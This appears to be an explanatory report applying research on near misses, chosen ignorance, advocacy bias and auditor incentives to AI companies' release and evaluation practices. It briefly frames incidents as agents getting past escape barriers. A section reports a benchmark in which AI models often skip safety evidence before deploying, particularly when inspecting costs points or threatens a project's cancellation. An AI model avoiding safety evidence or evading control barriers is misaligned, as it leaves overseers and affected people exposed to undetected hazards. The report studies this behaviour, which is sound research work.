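*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined responses to hazards such as a hurricane and a storm that threatened an oil rig. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes its finding that people underestimate later danger when they interpret near misses as "disasters that did not occur". People who see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened tend to take more care. The wording of an incident report could therefore affect the next decision. "All five escape attempts failed" encourages complacency more than "agents got past two of the three barriers" does, even if both are true.

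Dillon and Tinsley worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The participants also responded to short descriptions of hazards, with no colleagues to consult or system to inspect. The experiments give some support to Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch. They may also help explain the missed warnings before July 2026, but only for staff who knew of the earlier attempts.

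### Choosing not to know

An executive can avoid guilt by never asking for the test logs. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) studied this kind of ignorance with a choice about money. One player could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When players could see both payments, 74% chose the equal split.

In another version, players saw only their own payments. The stranger's payments were either the same as before or swapped, in which case taking $6 was also better for the stranger. Players could find out which for free by clicking a button, but about half did not. Among players whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 37% chose the equal split. Some of the people who had looked generous in the first version were apparently willing to be selfish if they could avoid knowing that their choice left the stranger worse off.

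In a comment on the original study, Larson and Capra (2009) suspected that the click itself might have put people off. They made both choices equally easy by having players open one of two folders, and arranged the payments so that the researchers could not tell who had chosen what. The share of players choosing the equal split fell from 78% to 22%. The size of this drop is very uncertain because the study had only 54 students, and only half of them made the choice.

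The default strongly affects how many people stay ignorant. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that 45% of players stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the facts, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to avoid the facts. A company could apply this to sign-off by automatically sending executives the written dissent and the list of failed tests, and recording any request to leave them out.

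An executive who chooses not to see bad results can still sincerely say they know of no reason for doubt. But the game is much simpler than a release decision. Players could learn what a stranger would receive with one click, whereas an executive may need days to understand a test log and could have honest reasons to delegate the work. A court may also later ask what an executive ought to have known, a risk the players did not face.

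### Whether AI models look before they deploy

Companies increasingly let AI agents do parts of their work, so it also matters whether a model checks for danger before it acts. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called SAFE, which measures models, not organisations. In each of 900 environments, a model plays a professional in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity and can either inspect safety evidence or deploy a system straight away. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and halting earns nothing.

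The environments combine five fields, three probabilities of a problem, four levels of severity, five costs of inspection and three ways of presenting the evidence. When the evidence was a named report that the model only had to accept, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the report 96% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 68% for GPT-5.5 and 48% for o3.

Skipping the report is sometimes the better choice under these payoffs. Suppose every hidden problem leads to a failure, and a model always halts when it finds one. Inspection then avoids a 150-point loss whenever there is a problem. If a problem has probability *q* and inspection deducts *c* points, inspecting gains 150*q* − *c* points on average, so skipping is better when *c* is greater than 150*q*.

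| Chance of a problem | Average gain before the cost of inspection | Costs in the benchmark worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 points | 0 or 10 |
| 40% | 60 points | 0, 10 or 30 (60 breaks even) |
| 70% | 105 points | 0, 10, 30 or 60 |

A model that tried to maximise points would therefore respond strongly to the probability. But raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points. The models responded much more to severity, although the penalty for failure was 150 points in every environment. For o3, inspection rose from 15% when the possible problem was negligible to 89% when it was severe. Caring about severity is sensible in real life, but the models mostly explained their choices as expected-value calculations, and their behaviour did not closely fit that explanation.

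Tafveez also tested whether models avoid evidence because it would oblige them to act. In a follow-up with 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when inspecting lost them no points and created no duties. Deducting 60 points for inspecting cut the rate to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. When inspecting lost them no points, a duty to fix any problem had much less effect, unless it came with a threat that the project might be delayed or cancelled. With that threat, o3 inspected only 40% of the time.

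The models mostly avoided penalties, whereas many human players stayed ignorant when they could have learned the facts without a penalty. But Tafveez chose some of the 50 scenarios because the models' decisions in them had already proved easy to change, so these rates would probably differ in a random sample. Points in a prompt may also affect a model differently from a real deadline. For a company that uses agents to check its software, the results suggest making inspection a required step that carries no penalty for the agent.

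### How well the effects hold up

The effects of advocacy and chosen ignorance both look smaller in later or larger studies than in the early experiments. Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results on advocacy with those of seven laboratory studies. One of these, by Babcock and colleagues (1995), used a fictitious trial. Participants disagreed more about a fair settlement and the judge's likely decision if they knew their side before they read the case. *Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combined 56 results on chosen ignorance from 6,531 participants.

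| Effect | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a side changes beliefs and attitudes | 0.87 standard deviations, the laboratory average | 0.18, the average of three measures among debaters |
| Knowing one's side before reading the case increases disagreement | 1.09 and 0.93 standard deviations | 0.65 and 0.39 in a replication |
| A chance to stay ignorant reduces generosity | 37 percentage points | 15.6 percentage points in the meta-analysis |

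None of the effects disappeared. In the studies that Vu and colleagues combined, 40% of participants avoided easily available information. But the later figures are a better starting point for applying these results to AI companies, because journals tend to publish striking results and laboratory researchers can choose topics on which people are easy to sway. Even among the debaters, one motion, about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, produced an effect on factual beliefs more than three times the average. *What's moral wiggle room?* (2024) warns that researchers studying chosen ignorance and similar excuses have used quite different definitions and measures, which makes an average harder to interpret.

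Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a smaller gap in factual beliefs, about 4 points compared with 10 for the rest, but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances. Years of experience made no difference to the auditors' answers. Knowing about the bias is not enough to prevent it either. People in the debating world expected it, since the tournament judges predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs at the online competitions, but debaters there still showed a gap of 7.8.

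The effect of accountability depends on whom a reviewer has to satisfy. Moore and colleagues describe earlier research in which people shifted their judgements towards the known preferences of whoever would hold them to account. Auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their own firm. A safety reviewer who reports to a launch manager would therefore tend to favour release, while one who reports to a board committee might not.

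There is less evidence about group review. The debaters worked in pairs and still disagreed after listening to their opponents for an hour, but they were trying to win rather than agree. A committee whose members share a goal might do better, especially if they record separate estimates before they talk. The experiment on the fictitious trial suggests that it would also help to let reviewers read the evidence before they learn what conclusion the company hopes to reach.

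### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the pollution regulator changed auditors' incentives instead of trying to make them less biased. Since 1996, the state's courts have required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

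The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random
- they paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year
- independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

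Engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, with most readings just below it. The engineers found 59% of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this to roughly 5%. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most. Plant owners had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of plants in the year before the trial.

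Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This also suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate, since the same firms could measure accurately when they had reason to. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, tried to be accurate but could not correct a bias they only partly recognised. The trial is strong evidence that better incentives reduce deliberate misreporting, but it doesn't show how much they would help a sincere reviewer who has come to share the company's view.

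Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could take the higher pay and a bribe as well. Checks would work less well if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Testing every combination would have meant 16 groups of about 30 plants each. The researchers have some non-randomised evidence that the accuracy payments improved reporting further in the second year, but by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the checks.

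An AI regulator could borrow parts of this design. Under current agreements, AI developers help to choose their own evaluators. A regulator could instead appoint the evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests. Repeating a test would reveal invented or careless results, but not whether the test was the right one. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the pollution itself, whereas nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe.

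Random assignment also needs enough qualified reviewers. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, and they all took the same kinds of readings. The four organisations that assess OpenAI specialise in different problems, so a regulator that assigned them at random might send experts on a model's inner workings to judge the security of a test environment.
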